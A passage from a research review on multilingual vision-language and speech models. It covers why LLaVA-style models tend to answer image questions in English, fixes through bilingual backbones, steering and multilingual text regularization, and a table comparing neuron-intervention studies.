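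The failure of neurons selected at the first step also matters for image translation. Researchers who record activations only while a model processes the picture and the request might miss the neurons that control the output language as the model generates the translation. They could test this by repeating the selection at several points in the translation.

### English replies to images

Images can also affect a model's output language when nobody intends it. In *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?*, Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024) asked four LLaVA-style models 7,740 questions in 14 languages, each once with an image and once with a written description of the image.

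The models answered in the question's language less often with the image than without it. The rate fell by 5.9 to 13.7 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, depending on the test, and by as much as 52.9 points for LLaVA-Gemma-2B. The image tokens might bias the language model towards English regardless of the question.

To find the cause, Hinck and colleagues trained 14 versions of the model with different parts and training data. Replacing the mostly English language model with a bilingual one reduced the problem by 17 points for Chinese and 7 for German. Replacing CLIP, a vision encoder trained with English captions, with DINOv2, which learned from images alone, made the problem worse by 20 points for Chinese and 11 for German. Translating the training data into Chinese made it worse by 16 points, and translating it into German made it worse by 37. This is surprising and may reflect poor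 machine translations.

They then steered the models without retraining them. They represented the sentence "Describe this image in detail" in both English and the target language, took the two representations from a third of the way through the language model, and subtracted the English one from the other. They added this difference at every word the model generated. With steering, the loss in correct-language answers fell from 8.5 to 3.0 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 68.1 to 51.3 points for LLaVA-Gemma-2B.

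Hinck and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the language model. The results from the bilingual models support this, but the steering experiment adds little evidence. Steering the language model towards German would produce more German answers even if the image tokens had pushed it towards English. Hinck and colleagues also intervened on a direction in the residual stream rather than on individual neurons, and did not test random directions.

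Later work shows that starting with a multilingual language model isn't enough to prevent the problem. In *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization*, Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues (2025) took Salamandra, a language model trained on 35 European languages, and trained it to process images using only English data. The resulting model described images in the requested language only 2.7% of the time for German and 12.2% for French.

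When they mixed about 315,000 text-only examples in many languages into the last three stages of training, these figures rose to 88.7% and 85.7%. Russian improved less, from 3.8% to 52.9%. Because the extra examples contained no images, the model didn't need training on images paired with German text to describe images in German. Training on English image data seems to have made the model tend to answer in English, which multilingual text could prevent.

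Speech models have a similar problem. *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026) calls it "Language Adherence Violation" and tests three remedies: clearer prompts, fine-tuning with language instructions, and having the model name the spoken language before it transcribes. *NeuPAT* (2026) instead compares how neurons respond to text and to images, then protects the ones most important for language while the model learns to process images. Its "language-sensitive" neurons seem to be neurons for text in general, closer to Xu and colleagues' text neurons than to neurons for a particular language such as German.

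Hinck and colleagues' paired questions would be well suited to testing language neurons directly. Researchers could use text to identify a model's German neurons, then measure their activations when German questions come with an image and when they come with a description of the image instead. If the activations were lower with the image, and raising them restored German answers, that would connect the neurons to a failure to answer in German that occurs in normal use.

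### Which studies changed the neurons

In four of the six studies in the table below, the researchers switched off or reset neurons they had labeled, then measured the effect on the output. Xu and colleagues did this only to neurons of the "unknown" type. Of the four, only Nakai and colleagues had chosen their neurons by language, and their models process speech, not images.

| Study | How it grouped neurons | What the researchers changed | Random control |
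| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fan and colleagues | Active or inactive for each language | All weights in five layers | Random layers |
| *MMNeuron* | By visual domain | Domain neurons, set to zero | For hidden states, not accuracy |
| Xu and colleagues | By response to image and text tokens | Only the "unknown" neurons, removed | Yes |
| Zhao, Choenni and colleagues | By culture | Culture neurons, set to zero | Yes, plus other cultures' neurons |
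| Nakai and colleagues | By language, for speech and text | Control neurons, set to another language's median | Yes, plus mid-ranked neurons |
| Hinck and colleagues | No grouping | A direction in the residual stream | No |
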